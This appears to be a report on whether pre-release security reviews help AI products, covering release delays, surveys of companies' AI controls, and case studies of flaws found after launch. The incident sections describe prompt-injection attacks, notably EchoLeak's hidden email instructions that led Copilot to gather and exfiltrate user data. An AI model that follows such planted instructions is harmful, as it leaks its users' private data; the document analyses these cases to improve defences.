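Critics doubt that the delays hurt Anthropic much or that anyone can check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a training delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, as a risk for investors. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The filing makes it more likely that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts. But the filing doesn't show whether the extra weeks made the next model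 safer.

According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei answered earlier critics in October by pointing out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. For outside checks, Anthropic's approach is to give evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that laboratories have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of a model that doesn't meet safety requirements. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary measures, that would give a veto to somebody with no stake in the launch.

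### Competition and the cost of delay

Amodei calls six weeks a significant delay, given the competition. Models that led Epoch AI's index between early 2024 and mid-2026 typically kept the lead for about seven weeks, which supports his view. Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, as Amodei put it in a quote reported by Tech Trenches.

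One objection to delay is that it achieves little if rivals carry on. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without reaching its safety goals, and laboratories in several countries should instead pause together, with verification. This objection applies better to the pace of AI as a whole than to a single release. If Anthropic's misuse classifiers are too weak, holding back the model prevents its misuse whatever OpenAI does.

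Amodei argues that a careful company can also push others to be more careful, because job candidates and customers reward good practice. He admits that the leading company has the most influence, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also concedes that a company that isn't leading can still influence others, though less strongly. thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for first place. Amodei's concession weakens the case for rushing a release to protect a lead, though a company that falls far behind may have little influence.

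Laboratories can also reduce the cost by selling something else. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. Share prices are a poor guide to the cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced its delays, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

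The shop can estimate what a delay would cost. Suppose the support agent saves €400 a day in staff time, and the reviewer wants an outside penetration test that takes two weeks. Waiting for the test would cost €5,600. If the shop launches now and tests at the same time, it risks losing up to about €20,000 in refunds over Christmas. On money alone, waiting makes sense only if the test has more than a 28% chance of preventing such a loss, which seems unlikely with the cap in place. This calculation isn't enough to decide on a delay over customers' addresses, because the shop would be weighing its own savings against harm to other people.

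Companies often compromise by releasing early to a limited group. On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers and said it would widen access over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had begun to fix. While only defenders have such a model, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. A limited release can also show how real customers use the product, including in ways that testers didn't think of.

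A limited release to vetted users leaves out the people most likely to attack the product, so a month without incidents is little evidence that its defences work. Some limited releases are also too short to reveal much. Astra, for example, went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and all paying subscribers were due to get it within days.

The shop could first release the agent to a tenth of its customers. If it picked them at random, an attacker with 20 accounts would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one into the group, so it would do better to invite people who have ordered from it for at least a year. It should also decide beforehand what would justify opening the agent to everyone, such as 2,000 replies that contain no other customer's data and an answer to every alert within an hour. After 2,000 such replies, the shop could be 95% confident that the rate of accidental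 leaks is below about 0.15%. For deliberate attacks, it would still have to rely on its tests and on the limits in the order database and payment service.

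## What practitioners report about the controls in place

Few companies seem to prepare a launch as thoroughly as the shop did. In surveys, most large companies that use AI say they have a policy for it. Far fewer say they have tested their own AI products by attacking them, keep a list of the accounts their agents use, or can trace everything an agent has done.

Survey answers are weaker evidence that a control is running than telemetry is. If a head of security reports that the company logs prompts, the logging may cover every product or one in ten, or it may exist only in a written policy. But surveys can also cover who is responsible for a decision and why a company left out a control, which no scan can detect.

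### The main surveys

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation assesses the security of AI tools before deploying them. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked a similar question for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) and found that only 24% of businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it had security practices for its risks.

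Other surveys went only to people who work in security or IT. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives results for individual controls from a survey of 113 chief information security officers (CISOs). Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, compares the answers that 536 practitioners and 57 senior leaders gave the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. For the *AI Security Decisions Report*, published in September 2026, Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals which parts of their AI systems they protect and who decides. The survey that Help Net Security covered in October also asked 1,100 decision-makers how well they can follow what their agents do.

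Vendors and consultancies run surveys too. Pentera, which sells security testing, published the *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers a survey in a report by Check Point, another security vendor. The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 CISOs, but its result on AI controls comes from only 70 of them.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result | Who ran it or paid for it |
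|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, academics and public-sector security leaders | August to October 2025 | Is there a "process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them"? | 64% yes (40% assess periodically, 24% once) | World Economic Forum |
| DSIT | The 31% of 2,112 UK businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI | August to December 2025 | Are there "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of AI? | 24% yes, 38% not yet, 31% no and no plans | UK government |
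| IANS | 113 CISOs | First half of 2026 | Which AI controls does the organisation have? | 66% a policy, 31% prompt logging, 16% red teaming | IANS, which advises CISOs, and the recruiter Artico Search |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners and 57 leaders | Published July 2026 | How does the organisation approach AI risk management? | A formal programme: 36% of practitioners, 50% of leaders | SANS, with the vendor Backslash as sponsor |
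| Zeltser | Over 300 security professionals | Summer 2026 | Which AI assets have dedicated controls, and who is accountable? | CISO accountable at fewer than half | Zeltser and Yu |
| Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Published October 2026 | Can you see what AI systems access? Can you audit every action an agent takes? | 84% and 49% yes | Sponsor not named; an executive of the vendor Illumio comments |
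| Pentera (vendor) | About 300 CISOs at US enterprises | Published March 2026 | Do you have tools designed to protect AI systems? | 11% yes | Pentera |
| TechInformed (vendor survey) | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Early 2026 | Is your architecture ready for AI workloads? | 26% ready or nearly ready | Check Point |
| BCG (consultancy) | 70 CISOs | March 2026 | Which capabilities are you "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities"? | Most have few AI-specific controls | BCG and GLG |

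Only DSIT drew a random sample. Zeltser and Yu recruited respondents through an open appeal that asked the community to help build a shared benchmark (SANS Institute, 2026). People who answer such an appeal are probably more interested in AI security than their colleagues, so their report may make the profession look better prepared than it is.

Vendors benefit from low figures, and they can get them by asking surveyed companies about a narrow category of product. Pentera's 11% may be accurate, but a company that answered no could still have good security.

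### Why 64% and 24% can both be true

DSIT put its question to companies that had adopted AI tools (21% of UK businesses), were adopting them (4%) or were considering them (6%). Together these groups make up 31% of UK businesses, so the 24% equals about 7% of all UK businesses with employees, or roughly 100,000.

A company that is only considering AI has little reason to have security practices for it yet. If none of the companies still adopting or considering AI had such practices, the 21% that already use AI would account for all of them, and about 35% of that group would have them. Including companies that don't yet use AI therefore explains at most 11 of the 40 points between the two surveys.

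Company size probably explains more. About 97% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than 50. In the World Economic Forum's report, however, "small" organisations have up to 1,000 employees, and those in the largest group each have more than 100,000. DSIT also found that 30% of all UK businesses had assessed their cybersecurity risks over the previous year, compared with 72% of large ones. If security practices for AI vary as much with size, a sample of large organisations could easily give a figure above 60%.

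The World Economic Forum and DSIT also asked different questions. Suppose the shop puts the support agent through the same supplier check as its accounting software. It could answer yes to the World Economic Forum because it assessed an AI tool before deployment, but an honest answer to DSIT would be no because it has nothing specific to AI.

People also choose whether to take part. If 35% of companies that use AI have a process, and companies with one are 3.3 times as likely as the rest to answer the survey, 64% of the answers will be yes. The true effect is probably smaller, because the World Economic Forum's questionnaire covered cybersecurity in general. DSIT's random sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The technical report for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) warns that respondents may give answers that reflect well on their organisation, and that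 badly attacked organisations may be less willing to take part.

The 24% figure is the better guide for an ordinary company such as the shop, while the 64% figure is more useful for predicting what a large organisation's security department will say. The 64% figure includes the 24% of respondents whose organisations assess a tool only once, so their assessment of an agent would be out of date as soon as the developer changed the model.

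Part of the rise from 37% to 64% in one year may also be due to a change in who answered the survey. The 37% figure came from 321 respondents to the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), and the 64% figure came from a larger group drawn from more countries. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point difference between samples of this size.

The SANS figures give some support for a smaller rise. The share of practitioners whose organisation runs AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers rose from 57% in 2025 to 69% in 2026, while the share whose organisation has a formal AI risk programme rose from 35% to 36%. Adding questions to a supplier form takes much less work than setting up a programme, which needs staff and a budget.

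Plans are a poor basis for forecasting further growth. DSIT says 38% of the businesses it asked plan to introduce practices for AI within twelve months, but those businesses chose the answer that they "may implement" them.

### Deployers answer most of the questions

Nearly all these respondents speak for organisations that use AI, and many of those organisations bought it. DSIT groups buyers and developers together because its definition of AI tools covers both those a company buys and those it develops. The interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues in 2020 and the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues in 2023 included people who build models, but both came before companies began releasing agents in large numbers.

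HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) is closer to a survey of developers, because it includes questions about models that organisations operate themselves. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI, surveyed more than 500 security professionals. It reports that encryption, governance and secure deployment are becoming common, while adversarial testing and the ability to see what a running system is doing remain uneven. These findings describe organisations as a whole, and there is no good figure for how many AI support agents are released with a refund limit outside the model.

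Deployers may also misreport controls that someone else runs. In the IANS survey, 15% of CISOs reported having output filtering. Some of the others probably use models whose vendors already filter outputs, so the true share of products with a filter is likely higher.

With supplier assessments, the error probably goes the other way. SANS found that 69% of organisations assess the AI risks of suppliers, while 47% trust suppliers to manage those risks without auditing them. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 16% do both. Bromiley concludes that their assessments must be form-filling, which is likely in many cases, but a company might also audit its riskiest suppliers and trust the rest. The shop could count as having assessed the support agent because the developer ticked a box marked "secure".

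### Individual controls

The surveys are more informative about individual controls than about AI security in general, but there is hardly any direct evidence about two of the most important controls.

| Control | What respondents report | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 66% of CISOs have a separate AI policy | Whether anyone enforces it |
| Adversarial testing | 29% of CISOs have tested their AI systems, and 16% use AI-specific red teaming | How many products they tested, and how hard |
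| Identity | 21% of CISOs keep a dedicated list of accounts that belong to software | Whether each agent has its own account |
| Permission limits | About a quarter of decision-makers name explicit permissions as one of their two main controls | How many agents have enforced limits |
| Logging | 31% of CISOs log and monitor prompts, and 49% of decision-makers can audit every agent action | Whether anyone reads the logs |
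| Shut-off | No direct figure | How many companies have tried it |
| Ownership | The CISO is accountable at fewer than half of organisations | Whether each product has an owner |

The CISOs' answers come from IANS, except for the 29%, which is from IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*. With 113 respondents, each percentage point is about one person. If the CISOs were a random sample, the true figure for red teaming could be between about 9% and 23%. The survey is good evidence that policies are much more common than tests, but it can't show whether red teaming is more common than output filtering, because the difference is about one respondent.

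#### AI-specific tools

Zeltser and Yu found that security professionals most often protect AI with the general tools and processes they already have. Features built into AI and cloud products came second, controls that companies build themselves third, and products made specifically for AI security last. Several surveys count only controls made for AI, so their results can be misleading.

The shop would score poorly in a count of AI-specific tools. Its most important control is a rule in the payment service, and the next is provided by the order database. Neither is an AI security product, so the shop could truthfully tell Pentera that it has none. A company with an expensive prompt-injection filter and no refund cap would score higher.

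BCG reports that companies with many AI-specific controls are better at mitigating AI threats. This is weak evidence that the controls made the difference, because the survey had only 70 respondents and a company with a large security budget can afford both the controls and more staff to deal with attacks.

But existing security tools leave gaps. Zeltser and Yu asked which AI assets had a control set up specifically for them. Respondents were least likely to have one for three assets that agents depend on: the layer that connects the model to its tools, the data flowing through the agent (including prompts and memory), and the agent's identity. The data and the identity were also the worries they named most often. A company that relies on its general security tools should therefore check whether those tools cover these three assets.

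#### Policy

A written policy is the most widespread of these controls, at least among organisations with a CISO. In the IANS survey, 66% of organisations had one, and 61% said they align with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The two groups overlap heavily, and neither figure is much evidence of what happens in a live product.

Practitioners give less encouraging answers when asked about enforcement. Business Today's *AI governance gap* (2026) covers a study in which nearly 39% of organisations said they don't consistently enforce their policies on AI use. Only 21% had active controls to stop employees from sharing personal or sensitive data on public AI platforms. The security firm Kroll found that 48% of respondents said their organisation had little or no governance over which AI tools it adopts.

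Security teams don't always have a strict policy for their own use of AI. In the SANS survey, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally without one.

#### Testing

In the IANS survey, 71% of organisations had never run adversarial tests on their AI systems, and 37% said such testing wasn't a priority. The other 29% had tested, but only 16% use AI-specific red teaming, so some companies may have tested once and stopped. IANS adviser Adrian Sanabria wants these tests to run automatically on every deployment, as tests of ordinary code do, but says this would take companies a lot of custom work.

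SANS found a similar result in a larger sample, where 30% of practitioners said their work on governing AI included security assessments and penetration tests. It also reports that 61% use AI in red teaming, meaning that they use AI to help attack systems of any kind. They may never have attacked an AI product.

Small companies probably test much less. Only 13% of UK businesses told DSIT they had carried out any penetration test in the previous year. If the shop is a typical small retailer, its 30 campaigns of hostile emails are far more testing than its competitors do.

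#### Identity and permission limits

In the IANS survey, 21% of organisations kept a dedicated inventory of non-human identities (the accounts and keys that software uses), 14% included them in their regular access reviews, and 13% had defined how to create and retire them. By comparison, 60% had a register of approved AI tools. Many companies would therefore know they use a support agent but have trouble finding every account it can log in to.

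The evidence on permission limits is indirect. Most respondents in the survey of 1,100 decision-makers agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they chose their two main controls, they picked explicitly defined agent permissions least often. Guardrails (constraints built into the AI itself), human oversight and external containment ranked near the top.

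Each respondent could name only two controls, so some of the three quarters of companies that didn't name permission limits may still have them. The answers still suggest that many companies rely heavily on measures an attacker's email can override. They may also rely on human oversight less than they think, since 70% of the same respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system, or run a security investigation, with nobody checking its work.

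Companies already know how to restrict access for people. In DSIT's survey, 73% of UK businesses gave administrator rights only to specific users. Restricting an AI agent takes more work, because somebody has to decide in advance which orders it may read and which refunds it may pay.

#### Logging and visibility

The 84% who claim visibility and the 49% who can audit every action come from the same group of respondents, so at least 35% of that group believe they can see how their AI systems access data but cannot trace everything an agent does. If the support agent paid a strange refund, such a company might know that the agent used the payment service but not which email caused it.

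Some of the gap comes from the wording. A company that records 99% of its agents' actions would have to answer no to a question about "every" action. "Visibility" could mean anything from a full record to a list of products. In the SANS survey, 63% of practitioners named a lack of visibility into where their organisation uses AI models, and what those models expose, as a governance challenge. That is hard to reconcile with the 84% unless the two groups understood "visibility" differently.

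The audit question is the better one to ask a vendor, but the answer still depends too much on opinion. The shop could pick last Tuesday's largest refund and ask the developer to provide the email, the agent's request and the payment service's decision.

#### Shutting an agent off

Surveys rarely cover this control. The closest general figures come from DSIT, which found that 25% of UK businesses and 76% of large ones said they had an incident response plan. These plans may not mention agents at all, and HiddenLayer lists AI incident response among the areas that remain uneven.

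A survey about off switches could ask whether anyone has switched the agent off in a drill, whether its credentials stopped working, and how long that took. Asking only whether a company has an off switch wouldn't reveal much, because almost any company can stop a program.

#### Ownership

In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the CISO or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible. About a quarter of organisations therefore had no primary owner for decisions such as approving the support agent's refund limit.

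Respondents whose organisations hadn't decided who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report no dedicated controls for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The undecided group has only about 40 people, and the cause of the difference is unclear. Appointing an owner may lead to better controls, or companies that take AI security seriously may both appoint an owner and put better controls in place. Naming an owner takes so little effort that organisations needn't wait for better evidence before doing it.

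An owner also needs to know how much risk the company will accept. Jeff Brown, another IANS adviser, calls the lack of a defined risk appetite the most common governance gap his organisation sees. Without a defined risk appetite, the head of customer service would have to guess whether losing €1,000 a day is acceptable.

### Leaders and practitioners

SANS asked leaders and practitioners the same question about AI risk management, and half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley treats the gap as a real difference in perception and argues that a programme governs little if the organisation's own staff can't see it.

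The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Only 57 leaders took part, so 50% is 28 or 29 people. If both groups were random samples, the true gap could be from almost nothing to about 28 points. The leaders were also a separate group, not matched with their own staff. If they came from larger companies, more of them would have formal programmes even if everybody answered accurately.

Of the leaders, 50% said they had a formal programme and 44% said they were in the early stages of writing policy. Bromiley also suggests that some leaders gave both answers, but the two shares add up to less than 100%, so there may be no overlap.

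Such a gap between executives and practitioners is still plausible, since the two groups were much further apart in Cyentia Institute's survey on repair deadlines. Leaders see the approved policy and its budget, while practitioners see which products have been through the programme. To find out which group is right, the software firm could ask both about a single product. If the managing director says the support agent went through the programme, the reviewer should be able to produce its threat model.

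### Why companies leave controls out

Surveys show which controls are missing more clearly than they show why. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, a study of why companies don't defend their machine-learning systems. The practitioners had little training in attacks on models, which is the usual explanation, but their employers also gave them little reason to learn. They had trouble judging how much risk they faced, and their companies were organised in ways that favoured other goals.

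With 21 interviews, the study can't show how common each of these problems is, and it covers machine learning from before the spread of agents. But its explanation fits the newer surveys well. A red-team test requires people to understand prompt injection and delay a launch, and it may produce a finding that someone has to fix. A company can write a policy without doing any of this, so we would expect policies to spread first, as they have.

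Lack of skill is still part of the problem. In the SANS survey, 73% of practitioners said AI had changed what their team needs to learn, up from 51% a year earlier, and 54% said no established frameworks existed for auditing AI. A large travel company, one of the UK organisations DSIT interviewed in October and November 2025, wanted the government to set a standard framework for AI. The government had published its voluntary code of practice in January 2025, so the company's problem may have been that nobody there had heard of it.

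Misunderstandings can also make an organisation feel safer than it is. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that it used closed-source AI because the data would stay in-house. But closed source only means that the developer keeps the code private, and the tool may well run on the developer's servers. An open-source model running on the charity's own computers would keep the data in-house.

Other interviews describe security staff who identified a problem and were overruled. A medium-sized company in DSIT's retail and wholesale category switched to customer relationship management software that didn't support multi-factor authentication, where users confirm a login by a second method. It did so even though the person in charge of security had pointed this out beforehand. A respondent to the SANS survey said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore". Further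 training for either person wouldn't have changed the outcome, but a rule that lets the reviewer block a release might have.

Some companies also treat security as another company's responsibility. A large technology business that houses its clients' machines told the interviewers that whatever the clients ran on them was "not our business". That is reasonable if the clients know. But when DSIT asked businesses how security affects their software purchases, the most common answer (38%) was that it isn't a major concern because they buy from established companies. If a buyer relies on the supplier and the supplier considers security the buyer's job, neither will check what the product can do.

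Some companies without specialist staff limit their risk more simply, by restricting what their AI can do. A small business in the utilities and production sector told DSIT that its only AI was a heavily restricted chatbot on its website, which it compared to talking to the site. If the chatbot can reach only what the website already publishes, an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection can embarrass the company but can't take customers' data or money. The business also said it was in no hurry to use AI for anything else.

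## Whether reviews would have caught flaws found after release

About seven in ten of the organisations in the IANS survey had never run adversarial tests on their AI systems. How much that matters depends on whether a review would have found the flaws that outsiders found later. In four well-known cases, the outsiders described how they found the flaws.

| Product | Flaw | What an outsider could reach | Time from report to repair | Time the finders needed |
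|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot, January 2025 | A database open to the internet without a password | Users' chats, secret keys and internal logs | Prompt, according to the finders | Minutes |
| McHire, a recruiting chatbot, June 2025 | A guessable password and a missing access check | Job applicants' contact details and chats | Under two hours for the password, about a day until the company confirmed the full repair | A few hours |
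| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), January 2025 | Hidden instructions in an email | Emails, files and chats that the user could open | About five months | About three months |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | No rules on who could read or change the database | 1.5 million access tokens, private messages and everyone's posts | About three hours | Minutes |

### Missing passwords and access checks

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from outside. Most of the roughly 30 subdomains it found looked harmless. It then checked network ports other than the two that websites normally use, and found a database that accepted commands from anyone. The database held over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text.

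The oldest entries in DeepSeek's exposed database dated from 6 January. TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* gives 20 January as the release date of DeepSeek-R1. If the database was already open between those dates, a port scan before the release would have found it. Wiz doesn't mention any earlier review by DeepSeek.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents whose founder, Matt Schlicht, said AI wrote all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site sent every visitor's browser a key to its database. Publishing such a key is normal with this database service if the developer also sets rules for which records each user may read or change, but Moltbook had none. A secret scanner would probably have flagged the key but missed the absence of rules. A tester who used the key to request another user's record would have found the problem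 immediately.

Moltbook's repair took four rounds. The first secured the tables Wiz had reported, but outsiders could still edit posts, and Wiz then found another table with 29,631 email addresses. A retest that only repeated the original request would have passed after the first round. The editing flaw was an ordinary one, but it also allowed prompt injection, because an attacker could have put instructions into posts that thousands of agents read. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the exposed data before the repair.

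McHire gives more reason to doubt that reviews would catch such flaws, because its developer, Paradox.ai, had commissioned several. The chatbot screens job applicants for most McDonald's franchisees. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe their attack on it in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* They first tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only preset replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff, typed 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. Each applicant's record had a number, and lowering the number in a request brought up a different applicant's record.

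The finders said they could reach the data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai replied in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the finders had viewed only five candidates' information, and that most of the chat records contained no personal information. The figure of five counts only the candidates whose information the finders viewed, so it doesn't contradict their claim about how many they could have reached. Five of the seven records they downloaded had personal details, but seven is too few to estimate how many people were at risk.

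According to Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox had passed audits against two demanding security standards by February 2019 and had annual penetration tests, none of which found the flaw. Paradox told Krebs that it hadn't held its contractors to its own standards at the time of the audits. It had since tightened its password rules but hadn't applied them to the test account, which had been idle since 2019.

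A review before release might have passed the account under the rules of the time. A yearly search for unused accounts would have been more likely to catch it. The missing access check is harder to excuse, since two outsiders found it in about an afternoon. The penetration testers may have tested only the applicants' side of the product, or their contract may have excluded the staff login. The published reports don't confirm either explanation.

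Fox News quotes McDonald's as calling the vulnerability "unacceptable". As the deployer, McDonald's could have asked for Paradox's latest penetration test report, but the report would not have shown any problem with the login or the access check.

Krebs also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam, including a seven-digit password he had used for several other corporate customers' accounts. Paradox said few of the passwords were still valid. A review of McHire would not have covered this problem, because the malware was on the developer's device and not in the product.

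### EchoLeak and an established review process

Microsoft had been reviewing products before release for two decades when the security startup Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) explains that an attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Without the user clicking on anything, Copilot read the email in the background, followed the instructions, collected sensitive data from the user's files and hid where the instructions had come from.

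Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical and said nobody had exploited it, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. OWASP cites EchoLeak as a real case of prompt injection, but the only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who reported it.

A reviewer could have predicted this kind of attack. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that had already worked against a dozen products. In that attack, a model puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. Copilot had all three features of his "lethal trifecta", and a reviewer could have seen that in an afternoon by drawing its data flows.

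Microsoft seems to have seen it too. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed. So the controls were running in the live product but weren't effective against this attack. Aim took about three months to find a way past them all, and spent part of that time working out how Copilot was built, which Microsoft's own testers would have known already. Even so, a five-day review or an automated suite of known injections would probably have missed the full attack.

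The reviewer could still have asked for a stricter design without knowing the exact attack, such as one that stopped Copilot from using a stranger's email and internal files in the same session. Gruss, whose company sells protection for AI agents, calls the mixing of trusted and untrusted data the basic design flaw. But an assistant with that restriction couldn't answer a customer's email using the company's own price list, and tasks like that are much of the reason to buy it. EchoLeak may therefore have been a risk that Microsoft accepted rather than one its reviewers overlooked. The statement Goldman quotes doesn't mention the review before release, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

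Microsoft also took far longer to fix EchoLeak than the other companies took to fix their flaws. Aim reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Gruss thought this was very slow and said part of the delay came from finding the right teams and explaining the attack to them. Paradox and Moltbook could have fixed their flaws before launch in a day or less. If Microsoft had found EchoLeak before launch, it might have had to choose between delaying the product for months and releasing a much more limited one.

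A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found SearchLeak, another serious flaw in Copilot. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes an attack that combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws to steal emails and authentication codes through a specially made link. Microsoft has patched the flaw. If the summary is right, rerunning EchoLeak's emails after every update would not have caught SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived through a link. A conventional penetration test might have found the web flaws, and fixing them could have been enough to stop the attack.

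### Vulnerability counts before and after the SDL

Individual cases can't show how often reviews work. Microsoft has offered broader evidence for its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). It found that a product version built under the SDL had fewer reported vulnerabilities than an earlier version had over a similar period after release.

Microsoft's comparison of Windows versions from before and after the SDL has no control group. The code and the number of people looking for flaws in it also change between versions. Microsoft did the counting itself and had a reason to want a good result. A large fall in the number of flaws found is still some evidence that the SDL helped, especially if researchers were searching harder than before.

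A fall in the total number of flaws is much weaker evidence for the final review. The SDL also includes training, threat modelling and automated tools, and we can't tell from the total which part prevented the flaws. The best evidence for the final review on its own is still the change to Windows Server 2003's default configuration. DeepSeek and Moltbook needed similar changes.

The SDL results probably apply well to an AI product's databases, logins and libraries, which are ordinary software, but they apply poorly to the model, where a fix may block only one wording of an attack. Vulnerability counts are also less informative for a model, since one weakness could be counted once or a hundred times, depending on how many successful attack emails the researchers reported.

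### DORA's findings on change approval

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from DORA, a research team at Google Cloud that studies how companies build and release software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software development. It sorted them into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly the team restored service.

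DORA found that respondents who needed approval for significant changes from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. It also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

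The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it appears. DORA defines the groups partly by speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so some connection between boards and low performance is almost guaranteed. The finding on failure rates matters more because it concerns the benefit that boards are supposed to provide.

But the survey measured approval and failures at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. The survey could show no benefit from approval boards that prevented some failures if most of those boards were at companies that had many failures to begin with. The report's 3% margin of error also assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on.

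DORA's definition of failure is a bigger problem for security. It counted changes that degraded the service and needed a repair, such as those that caused an outage. Paradox's test account sat unused for about six years without degrading the service, and DeepSeek's open database didn't stop users from chatting, so neither flaw would have counted as a failed change. Only about 1% of DORA's respondents worked in information security. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence on whether reviews prevent security flaws, in AI products or in ordinary software.

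DORA's explanation of how approval can do harm is more useful. Slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, where more can go wrong. DORA reports that its data support this. At the software firm with a three-month queue, the developer might combine a new model, a new tool and a higher refund limit in one release, and the reviewer would then have to work out which change had caused a problem.

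DORA recommends that a colleague check each change, that automated tests run continuously, and that teams pick out high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. Its guidance on change approval also recommends building security controls into the platform, so that reviewers don't have to check them by hand, and keeps a role for boards in decisions that weigh an early launch against business risk. Letting an agent pay refunds for the first time is such a decision.

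A platform's default settings can prevent flaws like Moltbook's. Wiz suggests that AI tools could turn on access rules by default when they set up the kind of database Moltbook used. That would have protected Moltbook's founder, who hadn't written the code and might not have known what to ask a reviewer.

AI products also change in ways that DORA's methods don't cover. If a vendor updates the model behind the support agent, the shop may have no change of its own for a colleague to check, so it would have to rely on its automated tests.

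### What the incidents leave out

Before launch, a reviewer has hundreds of accounts to consider and doesn't know which one matters, which is easy to forget once a flaw has been found. The case that a review would have caught the flaws is stronger for DeepSeek and Moltbook, because the people who found them didn't know what they were looking for either and still needed only minutes. It is weaker for EchoLeak, which took specialists months to find.

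The times researchers took to find these flaws are probably too optimistic a guide to reviews in general, because researchers publish when they find something and seldom report looking at a product and finding nothing. Paradox's penetration testers presumably spent days on the company's products.

Researchers are more likely to find flaws in products that attract public attention. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was in the news and Moltbook because it had gone viral. Aim chose one of the most widely used AI assistants. Carroll and Curry looked at McHire after seeing complaints on Reddit about its strange answers. Thousands of less famous products may have the same flaws that nobody has looked for.

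Suppose 200 products each have a missing access check shortly before release. Half are reviewed, and the reviews catch 90% of the flaws, which leaves 10 in the reviewed products and 100 in the others. Reviewed products tend to come from larger, better-known companies, so suppose also that researchers examine all of them but only one in ten of the others. They would report 10 flaws in each group. Someone counting incidents would conclude that reviews made no difference, although they had caught 90 flaws that were never made public.

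The kind of flaw that gets reported also depends on who looks for it. Three of the four cases in the table are basic failures, and Wiz found two of them. Wiz concludes from the DeepSeek case that the immediate dangers of AI products come from the infrastructure around them, but it specialises in cloud infrastructure. Aim, which specialises in AI, found a flaw in how an AI assistant handles text. Four cases are far too few to estimate how common each kind of flaw is.

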